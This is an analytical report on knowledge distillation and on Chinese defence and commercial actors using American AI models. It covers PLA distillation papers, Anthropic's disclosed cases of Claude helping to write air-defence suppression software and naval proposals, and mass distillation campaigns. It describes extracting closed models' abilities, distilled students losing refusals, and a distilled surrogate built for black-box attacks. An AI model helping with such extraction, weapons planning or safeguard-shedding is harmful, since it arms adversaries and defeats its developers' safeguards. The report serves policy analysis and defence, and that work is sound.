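Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, set out the textbook version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Suppose that a large image model, the teacher, has to decide whether a photograph shows a truck, a bus or a bicycle. It gives each option i a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

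q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the "temperature", a number that the researcher chooses. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, or "softer".

| Option | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A person labelling the photograph would write only "truck". The teacher's probabilities also show that a truck looks more like a bus than like a bicycle. At temperature 1, the two wrong options share only 13% of the probability, so they hardly affect training. Raising the temperature to 2 increases their share to 33%.

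The student produces its own probabilities, p_i, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce a penalty called the loss:

L = (1 − a) × (−ln p_truck) + a × T² × Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

The term −ln p_truck is small when the student, at temperature 1, gives the true label a high probability. The sum after T² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's when both use temperature T. The researcher sets a, between 0 and 1, to balance the true label against the teacher's probabilities. The factor T² keeps a high temperature from weakening the teacher's influence.

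Two students can both recognise the truck but rank the wrong answers differently. The first gives truck, bus and bicycle the same scores as the teacher (4, 2 and 0), while the second gives them 4, 0 and 2, which makes a bicycle more likely than a bus. Both give "truck" a probability of 0.87, so the label term is 0.14 for each, and training on labels alone would not distinguish between them. At temperature 2, however, the divergence is zero for the first student and 0.155 for the second, or 0.62 when multiplied by T². With a = 0.5, their losses are 0.07 and 0.38. Further training will therefore push the second student towards the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers.

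### What a closed model gives its users

This method requires the teacher's scores, which anyone with the model's parameters can read. Customers of a closed model usually get only text, but they can still train a student on that text as if a human expert had written it. For each word in the teacher's answer, training raises the probability that the student assigns to that word, given the same question and preceding words.

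A chatbot's written answers convey some of the information in its probabilities, but inefficiently. If a chatbot had the probabilities in the table and answered the same question a hundred times at temperature 1, it would answer "truck" about 87 times, "bus" about 12 times and "bicycle" once or twice. Researchers who cannot see the probabilities can therefore recover some of this information by paying for repeated answers.

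A student model learns more from written reasoning than from a bare answer, because the reasoning gives it every intermediate step to imitate. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains that many US developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning ("chain of thought") for this reason, though the protection is imperfect.

A strong model can also help train a weaker one without having it copy the strong model's answers. According to CNAS, the strong model can create practice material, remove errors from training data and grade the weaker model's attempts. The North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku for the first of these tasks, generating texts for a classifier. Of these tasks, grading depends most on the strong model's quality. Almost any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still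 works properly after translation into another programming language.

### Unit 96941's code summariser

The researcher You and five colleagues, who all give PLA Unit 96941 as their address, used the simple version of distillation, training on answers alone. They wanted a model that could write code summaries, sentences that tell programmers what a piece of code does. They write in their paper that anyone who uses ChatGPT for this has to send the code to an "untrusted third party". They therefore had GPT-3.5 write example summaries and used these to train an open-source model with 350 million parameters. According to the Reuters report on MyJoyOnline, the model was meant for military networks.

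The abstract gives no dataset or scores for its claim that the small model is comparable to GPT-3.5 at this task. Cheung quotes the paper as finding "no significant differences" in accuracy, completeness or concision between the two models' summaries.

The earlier American study by Su and McMillan, whose abstract the Chinese one closely follows, is the best guide to how such a result is produced. The two studies also share the student model's size, the three criteria and the main finding. In June 2023 Su and McMillan asked GPT-3.5 for a one-sentence description of each of 2.15 million Java methods, which are short, self-contained pieces of code. They then trained student models of several sizes on the answers.

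- On METEOR, a measure of how closely the student's wording matched GPT-3.5's, the 350-million-parameter student scored 40.7 after training on 170,000 examples and 44.8 after training on all 2.15 million.
- A student with 15.5 billion parameters reached 46.4 with 1.25 million examples. Its training took 195 hours, against 6.5 hours for the 350-million-parameter student on the same examples.
- A student with only 38 million parameters did slightly worse with all the examples (32.1) than with the fewest (33.9), probably because it was too small to make use of them.

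Fifteen people with computing degrees then compared 450 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written them. They preferred GPT-3.5's summary 52% of the time and the 350-million-parameter student's 46% of the time, and their ratings of the two models for accuracy, completeness and concision did not differ significantly. Five other people judged 150 of the pairs again and preferred GPT-3.5 by 56% to 43%, but only 59% of their verdicts matched the first group's. The student was close to its teacher on this one task, but raters who disagree this much can easily miss a modest difference in quality, so the two may not be equally good.

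Su and McMillan also measured what GPT-3.5 contributed. They trained the same student model once on 170,000 code summaries by human programmers and once on GPT-3.5's summaries of the same code. Raters preferred the student trained on GPT-3.5's summaries by 71% to 24%, although its advantages in accuracy and completeness were not statistically significant. The American model's outputs were therefore useful here even though free human examples were available.

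The distillation took little money or computing time. Li and colleagues at Xidian University paid $1.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens for a version of GPT-3.5. If a typical Java method takes 150 tokens and its summary 25, 2.15 million summaries would cost about $600 at those prices. Training the 350-million-parameter student model on them took 10.5 hours on a workstation.

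Unit 96941 may not have paid even that, because Su and McMillan published both GPT-3.5's answers and their student model. Reuters calls the unit's student a "domestic model", but the abstract describes it only as open source. It has 350 million parameters, the same number as the American model that Su and McMillan recommend. If the unit used that model, both the teacher and the student came from the United States.

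The researchers probably used GPT-3.5 to summarise ordinary code and intended the student model for the unit's sensitive code. Sending the sensitive code to OpenAI, as the Reuters account implies they did, would have defeated the purpose of the exercise. If the unit contacted OpenAI at all, the company probably saw only requests to describe ordinary code.

Whether the unit does cyber warfare or belongs to the Rocket Force makes little difference here, because either would have software to maintain. The paper is good evidence that PLA engineers trained a model on GPT-3.5's outputs for use on code they wanted to keep secret. Neither Reuters nor Cheung reports that the unit's programmers adopted the model.

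### The Xidian experiment

Li and colleagues attempted the harder task of transferring GPT-3.5's reasoning to another model. They have only a weak link to the armed forces, but their results show where distillation works and where it fails.

The researchers first had GPT-3.5 work through all the training questions. Then they grouped similar questions, chose a representative question with a correct solution from each group, and showed these to GPT-3.5 as examples before it worked through the whole set again. On addition and subtraction problems, their changes raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77% to 91%. Finally, they trained student models with 60 to 355 million parameters on GPT-3.5's written solutions. The table compares GPT-3.5 with one of these students, a 220-million-parameter version of Google's T5.

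| Test | GPT-3.5, % correct | Student, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a single equation | 91 | 5 |
| Addition and subtraction | 91 | 10 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 98 | 12 |
| Variations on simple word problems | 79 | 9 |
| Working out dates | 79 | 79 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 63 | 60 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 82 | 60 |
| Coin flips | 100 | 100 |

The student did well on puzzles with a fixed format and few possible answers. In the coin test, for example, it only has to say whether a coin still shows heads after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. Arithmetic problems require a new calculation each time, and there the student probably learned what a solution looks like without learning to calculate. The training sets had only 258 to 700 questions each, and the test questions came from the same collections, so even the good scores show only that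 the student had learned a particular type of puzzle.

The team also trained the same student on eight solutions to each question. Its score on shuffled objects rose to 75%, above GPT-3.5's 63%, so a student can outperform its teacher on a narrow task. Its score on addition and subtraction rose only to 13%. Li and colleagues found the overall gain disappointing and attributed this to GPT-3.5's eight solutions often being too similar.

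The researchers nevertheless conclude that small models can acquire excellent logical reasoning through distillation, although their arithmetic results contradict this. Cheung repeats their statement that the method could "greatly improve" performance. Some scores doubled, but one student model's score on addition and subtraction rose only from 4% to 8%.

Cheung also told Reuters that Chinese military scientists were systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decision-making. The Xidian paper shows researchers trying to capture such steps, but not for any of those purposes, and a model that gets nine out of ten simple sums wrong would be useless for them. The small size of the student models probably explains the poor results more than the method does. DeepSeek-R1-70B, which CETC used for its reports on simulated battles, also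 learned from another model's written reasoning, but it has about 300 times as many parameters as the student in the table.

### Smaller models for drones, ships and cameras

Two other papers in the Reuters review have a more obvious military use. According to MyJoyOnline, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology described in 2024 how they had shrunk an image-processing model to fit on drones, which could then analyse live video and support navigation and targeting decisions even after losing communications. In a study published in early 2026, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

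Here engineers use distillation because a large image model needs more computing power and electricity than a small aircraft can provide. They train a compact student model to give nearly the same results. If they have the large model on their own machines, they can read its scores and use the 2015 method directly, without needing an account with a foreign company.

Reuters identifies no foreign teacher for either project, and nothing in its account suggests that a foreign model was involved. One could still have played a part, since the larger image model might have started as a foreign open-weight model, and some closed chatbots can label pictures. The two papers are good evidence that the PLA wants compact models that work offline, but they should not count as cases of military dependence on American AI. Cheung also found papers, some by PLA authors, on hiding a model's origin, so a lack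 of visible traces in a finished student model would not prove that no foreign model was used.

Policing also needs compact models. Engineers at CETC's smart-city institute distilled large security models to run on the processors inside street cameras, which can pick out faces in a crowd in poor light. Cheung thinks most distillation for public security starts from Chinese models, though some may have learned from Western ones.

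Cheung also overstates the evidence in crediting CETC's 30th Research Institute with building distilled tools for gathering intelligence, spotting malware and finding the source of cyberattacks. The paper cited is called "Survey on applications of large language models in cyber threat analysis", and a survey normally describes what other people have built.

### Limits of a distilled model

A student model learns only the abilities that its training examples exercise. Unit 96941's model can presumably write a sentence about a piece of code, but nobody trained it to find faults in the code or answer follow-up questions. Su and McMillan cite a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues, who argued that small models trained to imitate everything ChatGPT does will perform poorly on requests unlike their training examples. Training a model for one task avoids much of this problem, but a military user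 with ten tasks may then need ten sets of examples.

A student model also stops improving when its training ends, and its owner needs access to the next teacher model to benefit from it. GPT-3.5 was more than two years old when You and colleagues published their work. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected capabilities and does not amount to "achieving independence from frontier AI".

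A student model learns its teacher's mistakes as readily as its correct answers. In the Notre Dame study, raters judged about 90% of GPT-3.5's summaries accurate, so roughly one training example in ten may have been faulty. The researchers removed summaries that were empty or not in English but did not check the rest for errors. GPT-3.5 was still a better source than the programmers who wrote the code, since raters judged only 74% of the programmers' summaries accurate.

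Training can add new mistakes too. One piece of code in the study stops with an error if the user asks for a time that has already passed. A student model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries wrote that the error occurs if the requested time "is not found". This is plausible but wrong, and a programmer who relied on it would look for the fault in the wrong place.

Filtering out a teacher's errors is easiest when the right answers are known, as they are for arithmetic puzzles. Developers can also keep only the answers that the teacher gives consistently, and Cheung reports that a team at Guizhou Minzu University did this with GPT-3.5. This method removes random errors but keeps any that the teacher makes every time. Errors are harder to filter out for military questions, because many have no answer key and a foreign commercial model may have little information about the PLA's equipment and procedures.

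Distilled models may also lose the original system's safeguards. Anthropic told Reuters this, and Cheung makes the same point, though neither cites a test. Some of a closed model's safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, run on the provider's servers and are not copied. Others are learned, such as refusing certain requests, and a student model trained only on helpful answers has no refusals to imitate. This hardly matters for a code summariser, but it matters more for a general assistant. The assistant's military owner may welcome the loss of refusals, but the model could also lose useful caution, such as a tendency to admit uncertainty.

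It is hard to measure how much of a large model's ability comes from its teacher. The direct test is to train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs. Su and McMillan did this on a small scale, substituting human summaries for the teacher's outputs. CNAS estimates that the test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading Chinese model, and outsiders lack the necessary data. Small military projects are much cheaper to test. If a unit published its student model and training examples, others could measure the foreign contribution in days, but it has little reason to publish them.

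### Distillation as a threat to the PLA

PLA researchers also worry that others could copy their models. In January 2026 a team at the Army Engineering University published a paper on "data-free distillation", in which an outsider reconstructs a model's abilities without access to its parameters or original training data. According to MyJoyOnline, the team proposed masking some of the information that a model's public outputs reveal. A classifier that returns only the word "truck" reveals less than one that also returns the probabilities for "bus" and "bicycle". But plain answers from GPT-3.5 were enough to train a student model, so masking can probably make copying slower and more expensive without preventing it.

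A copy can also help an opponent attack the original. Cheung describes a paper by researchers from the Air Force Engineering University, the PLA Information Engineering University and an undisclosed PLA unit. They distilled several teacher models into a stand-in for a model whose inner workings they could not see, then used the stand-in to develop attacks. Cheung thinks the purpose was to prepare for distilling closed models, but the paper's title, "Black-box attack method based on improved knowledge distillation", suggests that the attack was the goal and distillation the means. A project on data security in the collection and circulation of military big data funded the work, which would fit research into the PLA's own weak points. An enemy that could query a PLA target-recognition model often enough to copy it could search the copy at leisure for images that the original would misread.

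## What have Chinese defence developers done with closed models directly?

Most of the Chinese papers on closed models, including those covered in TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, describe researchers who collected a model's answers and used them to train their own systems. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes three users in China who had Claude do military work directly. One built software for planning attacks on air defences, another prepared a bid to supply the Chinese navy with an anti-torpedo system, and a third wrote intelligence briefings on foreign microwave weapons.

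The cases are much more recent than the papers. Anthropic stopped the activity between December 2025 and August 2026 and published the cases on 10 September, about nine months later at most. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that weapons software was a new category for the company. Three of the six cases in that category came from China.

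### Planning software for attacks on air defences

Anthropic gives each person or group it tracks a number with the prefix GTG, for "generative threat group". GTG-17002, the defence researcher with the Taiwan scenario, had Claude write a Chinese-language software suite of about 16 modules, from the underlying calculations to the user interface, and took it through 12 versions. The suite covers electronic warfare (the use of radio signals to detect, jam or deceive an opponent's radars and communications) and the suppression of air defences. It ranks an opponent's sites by value and vulnerability and plans jamming missions over several days. Claude also drafted targeting instructions in Chinese.

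A simulation loads its default scenario unless the operator picks another. Anthropic lists a command bunker, an early-warning radar, missile batteries, major air bases and a regional headquarters among the 12 Taiwanese targets. The suite also models THAAD, an American missile-defence system that the US Army has deployed on Guam and in South Korea, so the researcher may have been thinking about American forces too.

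The default scenario is weak evidence of war planning, because a researcher seeking PLA funding would probably also choose Taiwan for a demonstration. Anthropic does not report where the data on radars and missiles came from, whether anyone compared the results with real equipment, or whether a military unit received the software. It counted how often the user mentioned particular weapons, but cautions that the counts reflect the user's interests rather than any capability achieved. Anthropic's account supports placing the case no higher than the fourth rung of the ladder, a military system built with the model's help.

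### A bid for the navy

The user behind GTG-17001 claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector. The claim was unconvincing because the user wanted the main documents in Chinese. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese arms manufacturer and wanted to sell the PLA Navy a system for intercepting torpedoes.

Most of the work was writing documents. Claude drafted a specification for the system's fire-control software, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a slide deck for executives. It used public information to compare the planned system with American ones, and wrote a briefing on US Navy equipment. After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to act as a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next version. Claude also wrote parts of the fire-control software and a plan for testing them.

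Anthropic says Claude shortened the work on certification and compliance documents and sped up the usual human review. The faster review is easy to overrate, because a model that reviews its own draft can catch gaps and weak arguments but may well repeat its own factual mistakes, and a navy's engineers would still have to check the design.

The specification was meant to win a Chinese manufacturer's approval so that certification and operational testing could follow. Anthropic does not report that the manufacturer approved it or that the navy saw the proposal. The software fragments put this case on the fourth rung as well, though at an earlier stage than the air-defence suite. The user's goal was a purchase, which is the fifth rung.

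### Briefings on microwave weapons

GTG-17003 used Claude for briefings on directed-energy weapons. This user claimed to write defence intelligence, edit an internal publication and lead a team of three. Over dozens of sessions, the user asked mainly about high-power microwave weapons, which disable electronics with bursts of radio energy. One of these, a vehicle-mounted weapon for use against drone swarms, had become public only days earlier.

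The user had Claude estimate how likely each candidate company was to have supplied a particular component, and trace who owned the suppliers. According to Anthropic, the purpose was to reverse-engineer the weapon, develop countermeasures and compare it with Chinese systems. Claude also helped compile a 23-page report for leaders on a foreign military's microwave programmes, and the user tried to work out which of these systems had appeared in a recent exercise. Some briefings had appendices of about 45 pages and a checklist for monitoring over the next 12 months. These briefings were for restricted circulation among senior Party, military or state security officials.

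All of this is research assistance, the second rung. Anthropic does not report whether Claude named the right supplier, and a reverse-engineering team could spend months on the wrong component if Claude confidently gave a wrong answer.

Speaking about state surveillance, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said governments were "effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus", The Next Web reports. The description fits the microwave briefings just as well, because an editor with a staff of two could cover a subject that might otherwise need a larger office.

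### Skilled users, and a second model

Across the three cases, Claude did the work of a software engineer, a technical writer, a reviewer and an intelligence analyst. None of the users seems to have been a beginner. The anti-torpedo user knew what a Chinese arms proposal has to contain, and the editor worked with more than a dozen databases. Anthropic writes that users across its weapons-development cases already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware. The expertise is plausible for the Chinese cases, but the claim about access fits the Yemeni and Russian cases better, because Anthropic describes no hardware in either Chinese weapons project.

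The air-defence researcher's self-hosted model had a "tool-use integration" with the suite. Such an integration lets a language model operate other software, so an officer could presumably ask the local model a question in plain words and have it run the calculation. Anthropic neither names the model nor says what information it handled. The most likely reason for using two models is that Claude wrote better code, while the local one could work with data that nobody wanted to send to an American company.

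In a similar case, a user tied to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish reports on covert online campaigns, and those reports described locally deployed AI models, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI notes more generally in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such users may turn to different models at different points in their work. A military developer that works this way loses less if it is cut off from one model.

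Anthropic does not say which of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models each Chinese weapons user had. These range from small, cheap models to some of the strongest then on sale. Mythos is absent from the weapons cases, probably because the general public cannot use it. Fable's absence is harder to interpret, because its stronger safeguards may have turned weapons developers away or Anthropic may have failed to detect those who used it.

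### How strong are the attributions?

Anthropic often states how confident it is about who was behind an operation. It had "high" confidence when it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. It states no confidence level for the three defence cases. The table lists them beside two Chinese surveillance cases from the same report.

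| Case | Anthropic's conclusion | Stated confidence | Published grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence software | Defence researcher linked to several institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences | None | Account metadata; content that safeguards flagged |
| Anti-torpedo bid | Someone associated with an unidentified arms manufacturer | None | Only the work itself |
| Microwave briefings | Writer using "state-grade tradecraft"; no employer named | None | User's own description; range and quality of the work |
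| Recruitment of informants among Uyghurs in Syria | Contractor for Chinese state security | Low | Use of Chinese; match with state security's priorities |
| Monitoring of dissidents and foreign media | Contractor for government clients | Medium | Official formats and recommendations; daily volume |

The air-defence case is the best supported of the three, since both the account data and the content of the sessions pointed to research institutions. But "linked" could mean that the researcher worked for the academy, studied there or collaborated with someone who did. ChatBIT's six authors came from two universities and two of the academy's institutes, so a Chinese defence project can easily involve several institutions.

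Shared accounts are another possible source of error. Anthropic found that one account used for virus research was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. If the air-defence account was also shared, Anthropic could have linked one customer's details to another's project. Anthropic gives no sign that the account was shared, and someone building this software would probably have ties to defence research anyway.

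Anthropic says it cannot attribute the anti-torpedo work to a specific entity. It rejected the user's claim to be American, and the Chinese documents alone make that a reasonable judgement. They are much weaker evidence of which manufacturer was involved, or of how closely the user was connected with it, because an employee, a subcontractor or a consultant hoping for a contract could have written the same proposal.

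The evidence in the microwave case is mixed. The user's description of the job carries some weight, because admitting to Chinese defence-intelligence work on an American service risks a ban. The argument from "state-grade tradecraft" is much weaker. Anthropic cites the user's ranking of sources by credibility and use of formal analytic frameworks borrowed from Western intelligence agencies, but the CIA has published a handbook of such methods, and Claude can supply them to anyone who asks for an intelligence report.

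Anthropic itself argues against this kind of inference in the report's section on hacking, where it writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In one example, a group in Changsha whose operators included two undergraduates used Claude against about 50 organisations and ran 13 automated collectors that gathered material from sources including public US military websites.

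Anthropic had outside help with some other cases. The design of one surveillance platform matched a company brochure that journalists had obtained years earlier, and a tip from researchers led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic mentions no similar help with the Chinese defence cases, and it does not publish account names, network addresses or session extracts that would let outsiders test its conclusions.

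The Chinese research literature offers some indirect support. The aircraft maker AVIC had already used Llama 2 in a study of electronic warfare, and CETC had language models write reports on simulated battles. Chinese defence researchers therefore try to build software like the air-defence suite, although this cannot confirm that the academy had a part in it.

The activity is very likely real. Anthropic could see the sessions, and inventing cases would be reckless for a company that shares its findings with governments and competitors. All three users probably worked in or for the Chinese defence sector. The evidence linking them to any particular institution is much weaker, and no published evidence shows that the PLA ordered the work.

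### Beijing's reply and Anthropic's stake

China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report, that AI should be developed for good, and that Beijing opposed distortion and smears, according to AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026). The reply addresses none of the three cases. The ministry would probably say much the same whether the allegations were true or false, so its reply is little help in judging them.

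Anthropic's presentation should be read with some caution because reports of Chinese officers planning strikes with American AI help the argument for chip controls, which the company was making at the time. Two days after Anthropic published, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, released an essay warning that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and calling for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Beijing responded by calling for all parties to work together, ten days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet.

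This stake is more likely to have influenced which cases Anthropic chose and how it described them than to have led it to invent any. Anthropic also published details that reflect badly on it. It admits that its safeguards stopped many but not all of the Yemeni group's requests, and that one banned reseller was back within days. It reports no refusals by Claude in the Chinese defence cases, even though the air-defence suite went through 12 versions.

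Anthropic says it picked notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. It does not say how many Chinese military-linked users it found or how many accounts it examined. Its biology section comes closest to providing a baseline. A search of 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That sample may include countries other than China and is weak evidence about weapons engineers, but it is a good reason not to assume that every user at a Chinese state institute is like GTG-17002.

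Press coverage has added little independent evidence. AsiaOne presents the cases as Anthropic's allegations. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* is less careful. Its headline says Claude coded "16 air-defense suppression tools targeting Taiwan", but these were modules of a single suite, partly for electronic warfare, and Taiwan became the default only midway through. The article also says the anti-torpedo user tested the system against US Navy equipment, which sounds like a trial, whereas Anthropic describes a comparison based on public information.

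### What other developers have disclosed

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have reported Chinese state-linked users, most of them hackers, police or propagandists. The closest to a military case involves APT5 and APT15, two hacking groups also known as Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) describes banning accounts that used infrastructure related to these groups. Their users wanted help with scripts, translation, technical problems and research on software vulnerabilities. Security Affairs' *OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian, Chinese cyber ops* adds that the users researched US defence and telecommunications infrastructure. The subject is military, but civilian intelligence services study it too, and OpenAI attributes the groups to China without naming a PLA unit.

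OpenAI's attributions of hackers can be easier to check than Anthropic's attributions of weapons developers, because hackers leave traces on their victims' machines that several companies can examine independently. When a researcher writes planning software on an internal network, almost all the evidence is available only to the AI company. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) compares ChatGPT accounts with groups that two security companies had already described. In at least one case, someone had reportedly also used the email address behind an account to send phishing messages.

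In a separate disclosure from October 2025, OpenAI described users apparently linked to Chinese government entities who wanted help with large-scale monitoring and with profiling people. OpenAI did not connect these surveillance tasks with the armed forces.

Google's reports also concentrate on hacking. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* found that attackers using AI were becoming more productive in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. One China-linked group used Gemini and other tools to compile information on individuals in Pakistan and on separatist organisations in several countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use, again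 in cyber operations.

Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that Salmon Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group with a history of targeting US defence contractors, used OpenAI's models to translate technical papers and gather public information. This too was preparation for espionage rather than weapons development.

Anthropic's three cases therefore have few public parallels. This may be because Chinese weapons developers prefer Claude, particularly for coding, but it is at least as likely that Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. The teams behind all these disclosures usually investigate hacking, fraud and propaganda, and an engineer drafting a naval proposal looks much more like an ordinary customer. The lack of similar reports from other companies is weak evidence that their models aren't used this way. For example, PLA engineers published a paper about training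 on GPT-3.5's answers, but none of the OpenAI disclosures described here mentions them.

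## Does foreign AI reach the PLA through Chinese commercial models?

The PLA can benefit from an American model without any contact with the company that made it. A Chinese developer can use Claude's answers as training data for its own model, or train the model on American chips, and a PLA unit can then buy or download the Chinese model. No American company would see the unit's requests or be able to ban the unit.

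Foreign AI reaches the PLA through Chinese commercial models only if a Chinese developer used American chips or outputs from American models, its model improved as a result, and the PLA obtained that model. There is good evidence that Chinese companies collected outputs from American models on a huge scale and that PLA units want models from the same companies. It is much less certain how much the outputs improved the Chinese models.

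### What the companies collected

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges (requests and their answers) by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. The September threat report that disclosed the air-defence software extended the accusation to seven developers and gave much larger figures for some of them.

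| Company and model family | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

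The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume both were active for the whole three months. DeepSeek sent about half as many requests as Moonshot in total, but over three times as many a day. Anthropic gives no totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which would not appear in a count of its own requests.

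These attributions are firmer than those in the weapons cases. Anthropic has "high confidence" in naming the companies, but stated no confidence level for the weapons cases. In February, it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services. The figures for each company may be less exact than the overall total, because some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

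### Traces in the finished models

Researchers can also look for signs of distillation in the models themselves. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, checked models' answers about their own identity for contradictions and compared the wording of different models' answers. Academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work, according to Cheung. When asked trick questions, Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These two models and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus ranked at or near the top of the paper's scale of suspected distillation, while ByteDance's Doubao showed little sign of it.

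A model's wrong answer about its identity suggests, but doesn't prove, that a company queried the foreign model. The web has many ChatGPT answers, and a model trained on web pages can learn from them to say it is ChatGPT. Qwen-Max's answer is harder to explain this way because text from Claude was much rarer online.

The study tested models from about the end of 2024, so it cannot show what the 2026 campaigns achieved. It is relevant to the DeepSeek tenders of 2025, because V3 and the closely related R1 were the models PLA units could download at the time.

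### Why volume does not show how much a model gained

Many of the exchanges were not new training examples. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot's traffic included questions from its own customers, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its software for developing models. An AI agent can also send dozens of requests during one programming task, and each may count as an exchange.

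Extra examples also bring diminishing returns. In Su and McMillan's study of code summaries, using almost 13 times as many examples improved the student model only modestly. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says the usual set of example answers for a large model covers about a million prompts. Alibaba's total is about 150 times that, so it probably includes much repetition, discarded material or other kinds of work.

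Lambert, who writes about the training of open models, argues that distillation helps mainly at the start of a long process. Developers first train a model on example answers, which can give it a basic way of reasoning in an unfamiliar field. They then filter and add examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Lambert thinks distillation has contributed a smaller share of the final performance as this later stage has grown. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. Lambert notes that leading open research projects have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger ones.

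Small campaigns can still be useful. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure included requests for Claude to grade answers, and good grading can guide training on many other tasks. Lambert thinks there were too few exchanges to have a substantial effect, and that DeepSeek was probably running an experiment or helping to start training an internal model.

Anthropic has the best evidence for a large gain. In its own experiments, distillation significantly improved coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. Distilled models also became more capable in biology and hacking, even when the examples contained little about either. However, Anthropic gives no scores and does not describe the models it trained, and a weak model can learn much more from Claude than one already close to Claude's level.

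Opinions on the overall effect therefore differ. In February Anthropic argued for chip controls on the grounds that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on American capabilities. A joint report of 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China goes further, attributing "much" of China's apparent progress to them. By contrast, Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls distillation helpful but "far from being the primary driver". Cheung, though alarmed by the practice, considers its role "not decisive".

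Just Security, an American law and policy journal, points out that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one distillation campaign, which depends on the ability the company targets and how well it uses the data. The evidence best fits the view that distillation is a useful shortcut but not the foundation of the companies' models. The effort the companies put in suggests that distillation helped them, but nobody has shown that their models would be poor without Claude.

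### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development" of K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand (Park, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). If both allegations are right, K3's development relied partly on an American model's outputs and on American chips.

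Moonshot had denied the distillation rumours a day earlier. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with companies, said K3's improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from copying existing models. Li Yutong (李宇彤, 2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports Moonshot's estimate that such changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. Such changes do not rule out distillation, because a developer can train a new architecture on Claude's answers.

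Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, objected sarcastically that Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports that outside experts complained of a lack of evidence and argued that a model's output has no copyright protection.

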